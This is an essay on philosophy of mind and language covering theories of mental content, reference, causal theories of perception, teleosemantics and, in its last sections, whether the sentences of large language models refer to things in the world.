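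The printed map is right about all five features of Barton but only two of Ashby. She is using it to get around Ashby, so Ashby is the target and three of the five features are wrong. As a result, she walks east from the church and misses her train. If her use of the map were about whichever town it fits best, it would be about Barton, and she would be making no mistake. The sketch is more useful to her because it gets four of Ashby's features right, even though it fits Ashby less well than the printed map fits Barton.

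On Cummins's view, the map in her bag is neither correct nor incorrect. When she applies it to Ashby, the application has its own content, that Ashby is laid out as the map shows, and this content is false. In his chapter *More about Error*, he also distinguishes the size of an error from its seriousness. If she had only wanted to find the church, the map of Barton would have served her as well as a map of Ashby.

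Even a true statement can miss its target. Cummins imagines an exam question about the finding that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone. The same is true of letters in made-up words that people can pronounce, and the best answer covers both. A student who chooses the answer that mentions only real words gets the question wrong, even though that answer is true.

Ruth Millikan objects, in her *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, that Cummins makes it too easy for a representation to have content, since in his theory it represents anything with the same structure. But a sheet of paper with ink on it has the structure of Chicago only if we settle which marks count, which relations between them matter and what each corresponds to. The map of Barton would also match Ashby if we read it strangely enough. Millikan therefore thinks that content depends on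 how the map's user is supposed to read it, which Cummins leaves out. This seems right, and it means that the paper alone determines neither the target nor the content. The two are still distinct, since a woman who reads the map of Barton exactly as its makers meant can still be in Ashby.

### How a name keeps its reference

The woman's position and purpose make Ashby her target. It is less clear what makes a thought about someone far away or long dead a thought about that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ava, who can believe something about the French politician Lionel Jospin without ever having seen him, even though the belief is a state of hers and he may be nowhere near her.

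Kripke's answer starts with a *baptism*, in which someone names a thing, usually while pointing at it or in its presence, as parents name a baby. The parents use the name with friends, who use it with others, forming a chain of speakers. A speaker at the far end of the chain refers to the baby, now perhaps a famous physicist, even if she cannot tell him from other physicists and has forgotten who told her about him. The actual chain determines whom she refers to, whatever she believes about it.

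Sometimes a description fixes a name's reference at the start. If the astronomer Le Verrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, he named it as the planet disturbing the orbits of certain others. The London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed a series of murders. Later speakers who pick up these names can use them without the descriptions.

A causal chain alone is not enough. Kripke imagined hearing the name "Napoleon" and deciding that it would suit his pet aardvark. A causal chain connects the French emperor to Kripke's use of the name, and to anyone he tells about the animal, but they are all talking about an aardvark. Kripke therefore required that each person who learns a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. This requirement matters for anything that repeats names, including language models. If someone along the chain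 lacked this intention, that may also explain why children who talk about Santa Claus are probably not referring to the historical saint from whom the name comes.

Even with this intention, Kripke was unsure that his conditions were sufficient. He described a teacher who tells a class that George Smith squared the circle, using the first name that comes to mind, which happens to be his neighbour's. The pupils don't seem to acquire a false belief about the neighbour. But if the teacher says that Newton was the first person to think that a force pulls things to the earth, they do acquire a false belief about Newton, even if they had never heard of him. Kripke said he was offering a better picture rather than a theory.

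Kripke's account also does not explain how aboutness arises in the first place. It explains how speakers pass reference on, but it relies on their intention to keep a name's reference, and, as he acknowledged, that intention is itself about the reference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both go back causally to Venus, so it is hard to see how Ava could believe that Hesperus is shining without also believing that Phosphorus is. Kripke can point out that the two names had separate baptisms and have separate chains. But Ava knows nothing about the chains, and her two beliefs still seem different to her. So a chain may determine which object she is thinking of, but her thoughts also need contents.

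### Grice's clock and pillar

H. P. Grice (1961) argued in *The Causal Theory of Perception* that seeing an object takes more than having an experience that matches it. He described a man to whom it looks as if there is a clock on the shelf in front of him. There is a clock there, but the man has this experience because an expert is stimulating his brain or using something like hypnotic suggestion. If someone moved the clock or took it away, it would still look to him as if it were there. Grice concluded that the man does not see the clock, because it plays no part in producing his experience.

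In Grice's other example, which *Folk intuitions about the causal theory of perception* also quotes, it looks to a man as if there is a certain kind of pillar at a certain place, and there is. But a mirror hides that pillar from him, and he sees the reflection of another, similar one. His experience fits the hidden pillar better, because that pillar is where the one he sees appears to be. Even so, he sees the reflected pillar and is wrong about where it is. So besides separating seeing from hallucinating, causation can determine which of two similar objects a person sees, even when the other is the better match.

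### The right kind of cause

A *veridical hallucination* is one that happens to match what is really there. Grice's clock is an example, and it suggests that a person sees a scene if the scene causes an experience that matches it. David Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, showed that causing a matching experience is not enough. He imagined a blind man with electrodes in his brain that can give him the experience of a certain landscape. A light meter on his head switches them on whenever the scene in front of him is bright enough. One bright day, he happens to be facing just such a landscape. The scene causes a matching experience, but he doesn't see it. In another of Lewis's examples, a wizard in front of a man casts a spell that makes the man hallucinate at random, and the hallucination happens to match exactly what is there.

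Philosophers call such a route a *deviant causal chain*, in which the right cause produces the right effect in the wrong way. The same problem arises for actions. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows he only has to let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused what he wanted to happen, but he did not drop the man on purpose.

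One could require that the experience be caused in the normal way, through light, the retina and the optic nerve. Lewis objected that this would rule out people who plainly see. If a camera and a computer sent signals to a blind woman's brain that gave her experiences matching whatever was in front of her, she would see. Requiring that the process usually produce a match doesn't help either. Lucky hallucinations could match a person's surroundings for years without the person seeing them, and an artificial eye with a loose wire might work only once, but its owner would see while it worked.

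Lewis's own proposal is that when someone sees, a different scene would have given her a different experience to match it. If we replaced the blind man's landscape with an equally bright car park, he would still seem to see a landscape, so his experience matched the landscape only by luck. Experience need not depend on the scene perfectly. A person can see even though a laser beam in her eyes would have blinded her, and even though a hypnotist has arranged for her to see any Martian as a black cat, as long as she is not looking at a Martian.

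Lewis's condition handles the light meter and the wizard, but his own example of a censor is a problem for it. A woman's eyes are working perfectly, and her experience matches the scene. A censor is standing by who would have given her exactly the same experience if the scene had been different, but as it is, he does nothing. Her experience does not depend on the scene, so by Lewis's condition she does not see. Yet it is hard to believe that someone who does nothing could stop her from seeing what is in front of her. *Censored Vision* treats the case as one in which a mechanism for seeing is open to outside interference.

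One possible solution is to use another notion of causation. *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* argues that a causal theory of perception needs causes that *produce* their effects, not just make a difference to them. The light from the scene does produce the woman's experience, whatever the censor would have done. But the light in front of the blind man also seems to produce his, through the meter and the electrodes. Requiring production therefore gives the right answer about the censor but not about the light meter, and Lewis's condition does the reverse.

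None of these conditions can serve as a general theory of aboutness. McIntyre and Smith point out that hoping and imagining need not be caused by their objects. A farmer can hope for a good harvest next year, even though that harvest cannot cause anything now. The blind man can also think about what is in front of him as "whatever is in front of me", but his hallucination alone doesn't let him pick out one of the trees and think *that tree needs pruning*.

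### Searle puts the cause into the content

Searle agreed that causation matters but made it part of the content. On his account, the content of seeing a clock on a shelf is that there is a clock on the shelf *and that its being there is causing this very experience*. The content of the man's experience in Grice's example is then half wrong, because the clock is not causing it. So his experience is not a perfect match that falls short of seeing, since it doesn't fully match in the first place.

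This is an attractive way to keep the idea that a person sees only if her experience fits, but it does not explain why the blind man fails to see. The landscape causes his experience, so the content of his experience is correct. Searle would have to add that the scene must cause the experience in the right way, which raises the same problem Lewis faces. It is also doubtful that a dog that sees its dinner has an experience about causes and experiences. Searle could reply that the dog need not think about causation, and might simply experience the dinner as the source of what it sees. But it is more plausible that the dog experiences a dinner in plain view this way than that its experience includes the exact causal route a theory of seeing requires.

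The woman at her desk and her duplicate in Strawson's distant region have experiences that we would describe in the same words, yet each experience is correct only if a cup in its own region is causing it. Searle's theory gets this right because the phrase "this very experience" picks out a particular experience without describing it. But the two experiences are as alike as the two cups, so matching can't determine which of them the phrase refers to. It refers to the woman's own experience because she is the one having it.

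## What sets the standard a state has to meet

Causes help to determine which of two similar pillars a man sees. Some philosophers have hoped that causes could also explain what a mental state presents, and so what would make it wrong. They usually test the idea with the example of a frog. When something small and dark moves past, certain cells in the frog's visual system fire and it darts out its tongue in that direction. It often catches a fly this way in a pond, but in a laboratory it may catch a pellet. Most people would say that the frog made a mistake about the pellet. Since the cells fire in the same way both times, the firing alone can't make it a mistake. There must also be a standard that the firing meets when a fly goes past but not when a pellet does.

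### A state that is never wrong

The simplest causal theory holds that a state represents whatever causes states of its kind. Both flies and pellets make the frog's cells fire, so on this theory the firing represents flies or pellets, and the frog makes no error when it responds to a pellet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. On the causal theory, her state represents cats or crumpled paper, so it counts as correct. Whatever causes an apparent error becomes part of the content, so the error disappears. This is part of what philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call the *disjunction problem*, because contents become lists joined by "or". The problem also arises when nobody has made a mistake. If Mick's talk of his childhood dog reminds Scott of his childhood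 cat, the theory adds talk of dogs to what Scott's thoughts of cats represent.

One repair is to count only causes that operate in good conditions, such as bright light and healthy eyes. In good light the paper would not have looked like a cat. But a healthy frog still snaps at a pellet in perfect light. The repair also relies on a standard it does not explain, because healthy eyes are eyes that work as they are supposed to.

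### What the state is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The usual explanation is that hearts helped our ancestors survive by pumping blood, not by making noise. A heart too damaged to pump still has that function, which is why a doctor can call it defective.

*Teleosemantics* explains error in the same way. It holds that a state's content depends on what the state or its user was selected for doing, either by natural selection or by a similar process such as learning. A state can then be wrong in roughly the way that a heart can fail. The standard comes from this history, so nobody has to judge whether the state fits. It is a standard only in a thin sense, since hearts being for pumping does not imply that anyone ought to do anything.

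Fred Dretske started from *indication*. One thing indicates another if, in the circumstances, the first never occurs without the second. A ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door, but it would stop doing so if squirrels began to ring doorbells, perhaps because the bells were made of nuts. Indication leaves no room for error, because if nobody is there, the bell did not indicate that somebody was. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, since a state can fail to perform its function.

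He saw a difficulty with some ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down to sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. The magnets have then misrepresented where the oxygen-free sediment is if their function is to indicate it, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Nothing in their history seems to favour one description, because the magnets helped the bacteria find the sediment by following the field.

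Dretske's first solution was to require learning. A creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing has no fixed list of signals that its state could be about rather than about the thing itself. Barry Loewer replied that learning stops at death, so every creature ends up with a complete list.

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that Dretske's theory faces a dilemma. If indication has to be perfect while a creature is learning, the creature can't make mistakes during that time, but learners make them constantly and people go on improving for decades. If indication can be imperfect, the state that guides a bird's feeding may have indicated houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks, each to some degree, and the theory doesn't determine which of them the state represents.

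### Flies, food or specks

Ruth Millikan explained what a state represents by looking at whatever uses the state, which she called its *consumer*. When a beaver splashes its tail, other beavers dive for cover. The splash means danger because diving has helped beavers only when there was danger. Similarly, the frog's firing cells represent *frog food* because snapping fed ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped. The match between firing and food only had to occur often enough for snapping to be worthwhile, so it need not have been reliable.

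Karen Neander looked instead at what produces the state. A frog's visual system reacts to size, darkness and movement but not to nutrients, and natural selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no frog has ever had. In her view, the firing represents something *small, dark and moving*. Others say that it represents a fly, or a flying insect. The three contents imply different mistakes:

| What the frog snaps at | If the content is "fly" | If it is "frog food" | If it is "small, dark, moving thing" |
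|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | correct | correct | correct |
| A small dark beetle that is good to eat | wrong | correct | correct |
| A moving pellet | wrong | wrong | correct |
| An experimenter's hand | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Neander's theory still allows for misrepresentation, since frogs with certain brain injuries snap at hands and even at their own limbs. But it does not count the frog's response to the pellet as a mistake, which was the case that seemed to need explaining.

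Fodor argued that evolution could not settle whether a frog's state represents flies or small dark moving things. If nearly all the small dark moving things in the pond were flies, snapping at either was equally useful. The standard reply is that a heart's pumping and thumping also go together, yet only the pumping helped the animal. This answers Fodor where one of the two features made no difference. In the frog's case both features mattered, since the fly's movement triggered the snap and its nutrients fed the frog.

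Paul Pietroski's story about the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures, poses a problem for Millikan's theory. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the red of the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore represents the absence of snorf, not the colour red. Yet a kimu with this state may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result, arguing that a tortoise could not otherwise represent anything as food, because being nutritious is not a visible property.

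Neander's theory gives the more natural answer about the kimu, whose brain states do respond to red. But Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, objects that it explains failure poorly. A toad that moves somewhere full of small dark things that aren't flies will go hungry, and if all its states are correct, they don't explain why. Neander could answer that the toad is right about the specks but unlucky in where it lives. They disagree partly about what content should explain. Shea wants it to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, whereas the scientists whose work Neander uses want to know how a toad picks out its prey.

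There may be no exact answer to what a visual state represents in an animal as simple as a frog. Shea sees no reason to expect the frog's visual system to distinguish flying insects from flying nutritious objects. This is much harder to accept about people than about frogs, because people can think of a fly without thinking of food. People also think about tomorrow, which has not yet caused anything, and about quarks, which are everywhere and so could hardly have led selection to favour one response over another. Defenders of teleosemantics hope to explain such thoughts as built from simpler ones or as products of learning, but the Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats the difficulty of explaining them as the most serious objection to these theories.

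### Swampman

If content depends on history, something without a history has no content. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact physical duplicate of him. This duplicate, Swampman, would greet Davidson's friends and seem to make witty remarks about philosophy. But no process of selection shaped his brain, so on a teleosemantic theory he has no beliefs at all. He doesn't even have a false belief that Davidson's house is his own when he walks into it. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, admits that this sounds odd, since a creature standing in a swamp would surely represent the water as wet and the bank as a better place to sit.

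Papineau nevertheless defends the theory as an account of what representation has turned out to be, much as chemistry describes what water has turned out to be. Putnam's XYZ looks and tastes like water, but nobody thinks it refutes chemistry, because it would be fake water. Papineau likewise thinks Swampman doesn't refute the theory, because he would be a fake thinker.

Peter Schulte objected that the comparison with water fails. Being H₂O explains how water behaves, but Davidson's history cannot explain how Davidson behaves, because Swampman behaves the same way without that history. It is also not enough that everything that represents in the actual world has such a history, since water is also the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the earth, and covering the earth is not what makes it water.

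Papineau answers that a natural kind is defined by whatever explains why its features keep occurring together. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have acute senses and large mouths or beaks, and all can swoop. Each group evolved this combination independently because it helps in catching insects in flight. Animals that represent their surroundings also share a set of features, such as recognising a thing from many angles and adjusting their responses by learning. These features also evolved many times, and a similar history of selection explains why they occur together.

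This answers Schulte well because it shows how a fact about the past can explain what the members of a kind have in common. It does not show that a state needs a past to be wrong. Papineau grants that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works now, and that theories without it can also distinguish true states from false ones. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, also rejects the reply that Swampman is merely fictional, and offers a similar argument using only real organisms.

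### Structure that makes a difference

A map of Ashby can be wrong about Ashby because relations between marks on the paper are supposed to match relations between places in the town. Some brain states may work the same way. A *structural correspondence* pairs each item in one set with an item in another so that a relation among items in the first set matches a relation among items in the second. Paired items need not look alike, so the proposal avoids the objections to mental pictures.

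Millikan objected to Cummins that such correspondences are far too easy to find. Suppose that three macaques have a strict order of dominance and that three pebbles are lying on the ground. We can pair each pebble with a macaque and say that one pebble "outranks" another whenever its macaque dominates the other's. Outranking among the pebbles then matches dominance among the macaques perfectly, although the pebbles haven't changed. The same method works for any two sets of the same size. If correspondence were enough, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London would have been a map of India before the British surveyed the country, because, as Shea remarks, they already corresponded to its towns, mountains and rivers under some pairing.

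The surveyors' map was useful because readers could easily see distances on paper, and these matched distances on the ground that mattered to the colonial government. Shea turns this into two conditions. The system must be sensitive to the relation among its own states, and the matching relation in the world must matter to what the system does. He also requires that the correspondence help explain how the system succeeds.

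Vervet monkeys do not meet the first condition. They have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so some relation among the calls matches relative height. But a monkey reacts to the call it hears and doesn't compare it with the others. Shea says much the same of the honeybee's dance, because a bee decides where to fly from a single dance. Both signals can still represent things by being correlated with them.

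Shea's best example of a correspondence that an animal does use is in the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. The hippocampus contains *place cells*, which each fire when the rat is in a particular part of its enclosure. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. When the rat is resting, its place cells fire in sequences that match routes, including routes it is about to take, and current evidence suggests that it uses these sequences for planning. If it picks the route with the shortest sequence, it is relying on a match between the cells' connections and the distances between places. If two cells activated each other when their places were far apart, the rat's brain would misrepresent the distance, and the rat would choose a longer route than it needed to.

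Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reports broad agreement that a system must exploit a correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. Artiga (2026) examines a stronger view he calls structuralism, which holds that using a correspondence makes something a clear and central case of representation, unlike a mere detector. On this view, the frog's firing cells would be a less central case than the rat's map.

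But Shea's theory still needs function, because structure does not determine what counts as success. The longer route is a mistake only because reaching food counts as success for the rat. For Shea, a successful outcome must be one that the animal can reach in varied circumstances, and that evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to the animal's survival has helped to preserve. Since learning can do this within a single lifetime, a Swampman could presumably acquire some contents after a while.

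### Giving reasons and holding oneself to the object

A parrot can learn to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and may do so as reliably as a person. Robert Brandom used such a parrot in *Making It Explicit* (1994) to argue that reliability is not enough to give the words content. A person who says them commits herself to the thing being coloured and not green, and other people may ask for her reasons. For Brandom, the content of a claim consists in what follows from it, what would justify it and what it rules out. The parrot's squawk has none of these connections to other claims.

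On this account, people in conversation keep a kind of score of what each speaker has committed herself to and whether she is entitled to it. If the woman says that there is coffee in her cup, a colleague who has just drunk it will note her commitment and reject it. Brandom denied that the group therefore decides what is correct, which would mean that a whole office could not be wrong about a cup. Each person distinguishes what others believe from what is actually so, the others do the same with her beliefs, and nobody's score is official. He also argued that a claim about a thing never has quite the same consequences as a claim about what people are entitled to say of it. If someone secretly empties the cup, everybody in the office may still be entitled to say that it contains coffee, even though it is empty.

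This explains how people can treat a matter as independent of anyone's opinion. It may not explain what makes one person's score right, since every correction comes from another scorekeeper.

John Haugeland tried to give the object a larger part in setting the standard. In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), he argued that neither biology nor social agreement could account for truth. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the local yellow ones are poisonous. If a healthy bird rejects a rare harmless one, Haugeland thought, we have no grounds for saying that it mistook the butterfly for a poisonous one, because its mechanism worked exactly as it should. Shea would disagree. He thinks a state can misrepresent even when everything inside the animal works as it evolved to, because the surroundings may be unfavorable.

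Haugeland's own account requires a person to hold herself to standards that her results may violate. Suppose a chemist weighs a sealed flask before and after a reaction, and the second reading is lower. She is committed to the principle that matter does not disappear, so the two readings can't both be right. She checks the scales and looks for a leak. If the discrepancy survives every check, she may have to give up the principle. If she had just written down both numbers and moved on, then on Haugeland's view they would not have been results *about* the flask. Her results can show that she is wrong about the flask only because she refuses to accept combinations of results that her standards rule out.

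Both theories seem to deny content to animals and infants, who cannot give reasons or defend a principle. Yet a baby who reaches behind a cushion for a toy that her brother has taken away seems to be wrong about where it is. Brandom largely accepted this consequence and distinguished *sentience*, which animals share with us, from *sapience*, which requires taking part in giving and asking for reasons. A defender can add that an animal's states guide it well or badly without having content in the full sense. But then it is hard to see how a child starts giving reasons. She presumably learns partly by finding out that she was wrong, which she could not do if she had no states that could be wrong.

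Buckner's own theory may offer a way out, because it makes the agent responsible for detecting its errors without requiring it to speak. On his account, a state is about whatever the agent tends to get better at detecting as it learns from failed predictions. Someone who bites into a wax apple is surprised and gets better at telling wax from fruit, so her earlier state was about apples, even though wax ones also triggered it. Buckner places contents of this kind above those that come from natural selection or simple association, and below those that may need language and social life. Frogs, which learn very little, would not have them, but dogs and babies plausibly would. The theory is weaker for errors that leave no chance to learn. An animal that dies of its first poisonous berry never revises anything, so whether it made a mistake has to depend on what it would have learned if it had survived.

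### Painted leaves

Charles Travis denies an assumption all these theories share, that once a state has its content, the facts settle whether it fits. In "Pragmatics" (1997), he describes a woman, Pia, who paints the russet leaves of her Japanese maple green and remarks that they are green now. This is true as a remark about how the tree looks. Then a botanist calls, looking for green leaves for a study of their chemistry. Pia says again that the leaves are green, and this time she is wrong. Neither the leaves nor the meaning of "green" changed between the two remarks.

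In *Unshadowed Thought* (2000), Travis extended the argument from language to thought. He held that any way of representing leaves as green, in words or in the mind, allows more than one understanding of what it is for them to be green. Which understanding applies depends on the occasion, including what the judgement is for.

The most direct reply is that the purpose is part of the content. Zoltán Gendler Szabó proposed in 2001 that colour words come with an unspoken place for the relevant part of the object, which the context fills. When Pia talks about the look of her tree, she means that the leaves are green on the outside, but when she talks to the botanist, she means that they are green underneath the paint. The first content is true and the second is false, so each content again settles whether it fits.

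Travis can repeat his argument with the longer description. If the paint is a scatter of green dots that blend together only from across the street, the leaves may be green on the outside for a stage designer but not for a photographer taking close-ups. Szabó's defender can add a viewing distance to the content, and Travis can then look for another case. The defender probably could not keep adding details until every possible case was covered, which favours Travis if a content must settle all of them in advance. But a judgement made for a particular purpose usually needs to settle only the cases that matter to that purpose.

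The two sides often reach the same verdicts. Suppose the woman looks into her cup and finds a few cold drops at the bottom. She was wrong to think there was coffee in it if she wanted a drink, but right if she wanted to know whether she could safely put the cup upside down in her bag. Szabó's defender would say she had a different belief in each case, while Travis would say she had the same belief in both and the occasion determined how to take it. On either account, her purpose affects what it takes for the belief to fit, but whether it fits still depends on what is in the cup.

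## Whether a language model's sentences refer to things in the world

When Pia calls her painted leaves green, her purpose helps determine what would make the remark true. A language model that prints "Mozart was born in Salzburg" may have no purpose and no thoughts about Mozart. Its readers will still take the sentence to be a true statement about a composer and a city. Some philosophers think the readers are right, while others think the readers supply the meaning themselves, as they would if the wind had blown sand into the same letters.

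Whether a model's sentence "Mozart was born in Salzburg" refers to Salzburg is a separate question from whether the model believes the sentence or whether anything inside the model represents the city. Words can mean something that nobody had in mind. If a reporter writes that the bride wore a large hat and the newspaper prints "rat", the printed sentence is about a rat. A model's sentence might likewise refer to Salzburg even if the model has never had a thought.

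### Original and derived intentionality

This debate centres on the distinction between original and derived intentionality. John Searle explained it using thirst, in a passage that *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) quotes. A thirsty person's desire is about drinking, regardless of how anyone interprets it. This is *original* intentionality, which Searle called "intrinsic". The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" is also about being thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived* from theirs. A gardener who calls a dry lawn thirsty is speaking figuratively, since the lawn has no desires.

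On this view no sentence has original intentionality, whoever wrote it. A model's sentence could at best have derived intentionality, like a sentence in a letter, and would have to get it from someone. Sometimes that source is easy to identify. When a user asks a model to draft an e-mail, the user already has something to communicate, as Leighton points out in *Do LLMs Speak?*. With older programs that turn weather data into written forecasts, the source is the engineers, who decided which words would express which data. But no engineer decided that a model should use "Salzburg" to refer to Salzburg, and as Stone and Stojnić (2026) observe in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, nobody plans a chatbot's sentences in this way.

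Cappelen and Dever doubt that the distinction between original and derived intentionality separates models from people. In their example, Alex thinks that quarks come in three colours. She can think this only because she learned words that were already about quarks, so the intentionality of her thought looks derived too. That is plausible for quarks but less so for thirst, since a baby can want a drink before it has learned any words. Cappelen and Dever argue that even perceptions owe their content to evolution, which is outside the perceiver. But evolution has no thoughts from which the baby's could derive their content.

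### The octopus

Much of the current debate goes back to a story that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller told in 2020. Two English speakers, A and B, send each other messages through an underwater cable, and a highly intelligent octopus listens in. It knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Because it has never observed the things A and B write about, it could not pick out the one a word refers to if shown several of them. Bender and Koller concluded that a model trained only on text likewise cannot learn what words mean. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, connect this with an older problem about a learner who has only a dictionary and looks up one word after another without ever finding out what things they refer to.

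Cappelen and Dever object that Bender and Koller's test, which requires a speaker to pick out the right object, is far too strict, because people can talk about Feynman even if they could not tell him from any other physicist. They are right, but those people have at least met some human beings. Bender and Koller could weaken their test to require only that a speaker have encountered some of the things she talks about. The octopus would still fail, though a model that also learns from photographs might pass. Both versions test what the octopus has learned, and this does not settle whether its words would refer to anything, because a word can refer to something its user knows almost nothing about.

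### Bats and boots

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a sceptical argument that does not depend on what a model has met. It has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these attitudes.

It follows that everything a model prints is literally meaningless, including the sentence about Mozart.

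Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example for the first premise is a woman called Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes a flying mammal is stuck there, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. What she said still seems false, so her intention apparently counts for more than the interpretation everyone else finds natural. If she did not know which sort of bat it was, it would be odd for her to say the sentence. She can leave the meaning to someone else only when she is passing on that person's remark. They find the same dependence on intention in words like "tall" (for a five-year-old, or for a person?) and in pronouns. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman.

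Not every word is like this, so they add a more general argument. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and a community could have used any of them for anything, so anyone who uses a word must be following one set of conventions rather than another. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", she may be speaking Canadian English, in which a boot goes on a foot, or British English, in which it may also be the luggage compartment of a car. They argue that her intention determines which she is speaking. To intend the British meaning, she only needs a thought containing the concept of a car boot to lead her to speak, and she need not consciously plan it.

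Both cases show that something has to determine which of two meanings a word has, but it is less clear that this has to be an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves hold that Sita cannot use "boot" for part of a car among Canadians in Toronto, since she has no reason to expect them to understand her. Her surroundings therefore help determine what she can mean by the word. In the other case, the meaning may depend on which of two words spelled "bat" came to her from memory, and people do not usually choose that on purpose.

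### Does "bat" always get the same numbers?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base the second premise on how models process text. A model represents each token by a *vector*, a list of numbers. They claim that "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about mammals or sports equipment. If so, nothing in the model could play the role of Sita's two concepts.

A language model starts by looking up each token in a table, and the vector it finds there, the *input embedding*, is the same in every context. The vector then changes as it passes through many layers. At each layer, a procedure called *attention* updates each token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. Suppose, for example, that vectors have just two numbers, the first for animals and the second for sport. "Bat" starts at (1, 1), "mammal" at (2, 0) and "umpire" at (0, 2). If a layer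 averages "bat" with one earlier word, its vector becomes (1.5, 0.5) after "mammal" and (0.5, 1.5) after "umpire". Real vectors have far more numbers, and these rarely have such clear interpretations, but a word's vectors diverge across contexts in the same way.

Some older systems gave "bank" one fixed vector for rivers and money alike. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, notes that the *transformer*, the design behind current models, overcame this limitation. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that trained models do separate the senses of a word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a user who asks whether any mammals can fly and a model that replies that a bat can, and they say there is no fact about what "bat" means in this reply. But the word "mammals" appears in the question before "bat" appears in the answer, so in later layers "bat" will have a different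 vector from the one it would have in an answer about cricket. Their claim is easier to defend when a model prints "A bat is stuck in the window" with no text before it. Such models use only the tokens that come before a word, and here there is almost nothing before "bat" to separate the two senses.

They also point out that tokens are often not units of meaning, so that a model might process "Jackson" as "Ja", "ck" and "son". This proves little, because speech also reaches a listener as a continuous stream of sound, and as Stone and Stojnić note, she has to work out whether she has heard "I want a racket" or "I want to rack it". They also argue that training rewards only predicting tokens, so a model could at most intend to predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the *redescription fallacy*, because the task that shaped a system need not fully describe what the system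 does.

The argument from chance is better. Suppose a model gives "Salzburg" a probability of 95 per cent and "Vienna" 3 per cent after "Mozart was born in". The program that selects tokens will occasionally pick "Vienna", and it would be strange to say that the model then intended to communicate that Mozart was born in Vienna. When people hesitate between words, by contrast, they are usually choosing between ways to express the same thought.

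Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language, English\*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If a model's training texts were in English\* instead, with every word unchanged, the model would end up with the same internal numbers and produce the same sentences. This seems right, and it means that nothing inside the model makes "Salzburg" refer to Salzburg. But something similar is true of people, since the same ideas refer to different liquids on Earth and on Twin Earth. If a model's words refer, it is presumably because of where they came from.

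### Words with a history

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) deny the first premise on these grounds. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy first reads about Peano on an unreliable web page, which says that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her mathematics teacher. Her claim is false, but it is about Peano because she got the name from people who use it for him. A model also gets the name from such people, and Mandelkern and Linzen write that its inputs are "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use". If the model belongs to a community that uses "Peano" for Peano, its uses of "Peano" refer to him.

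This is a good answer to the octopus argument, which treated the messages in the cable as mere patterns, but a less complete answer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye. Kripke required each speaker in the chain to intend to keep the name's reference, and Gary Ostertag (2025) asks how a model could meet that condition. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention must be very slight, since many speakers could not put it into words. Perhaps it is only a general intention to be part of a linguistic community. They admit that they have no clear argument that models have even this intention, but they see none against it either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that an intention to speak English would not determine which of two kinds of bat the word "bat" refers to.

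Steffen Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can replace the intention Kripke requires of speakers, which is to use a name for the same thing as the people they learned it from. As Millière and Buckner explain his view, Kripke required this intention so that people would keep using a name for the same thing. Engineers build models to reproduce the patterns of use in their training texts, which has the same effect, so names and words like "water" can refer even if the model has no mental states.

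*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that the training texts serve only as data about which words follow which. The essay compares this to counting the occurrences of "and" in Kant without caring what Kant meant. The comparison is not very close, because the person counting does not use the counts to write new text, as a language model does. The essay also relies on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is poor evidence about whether its words refer.

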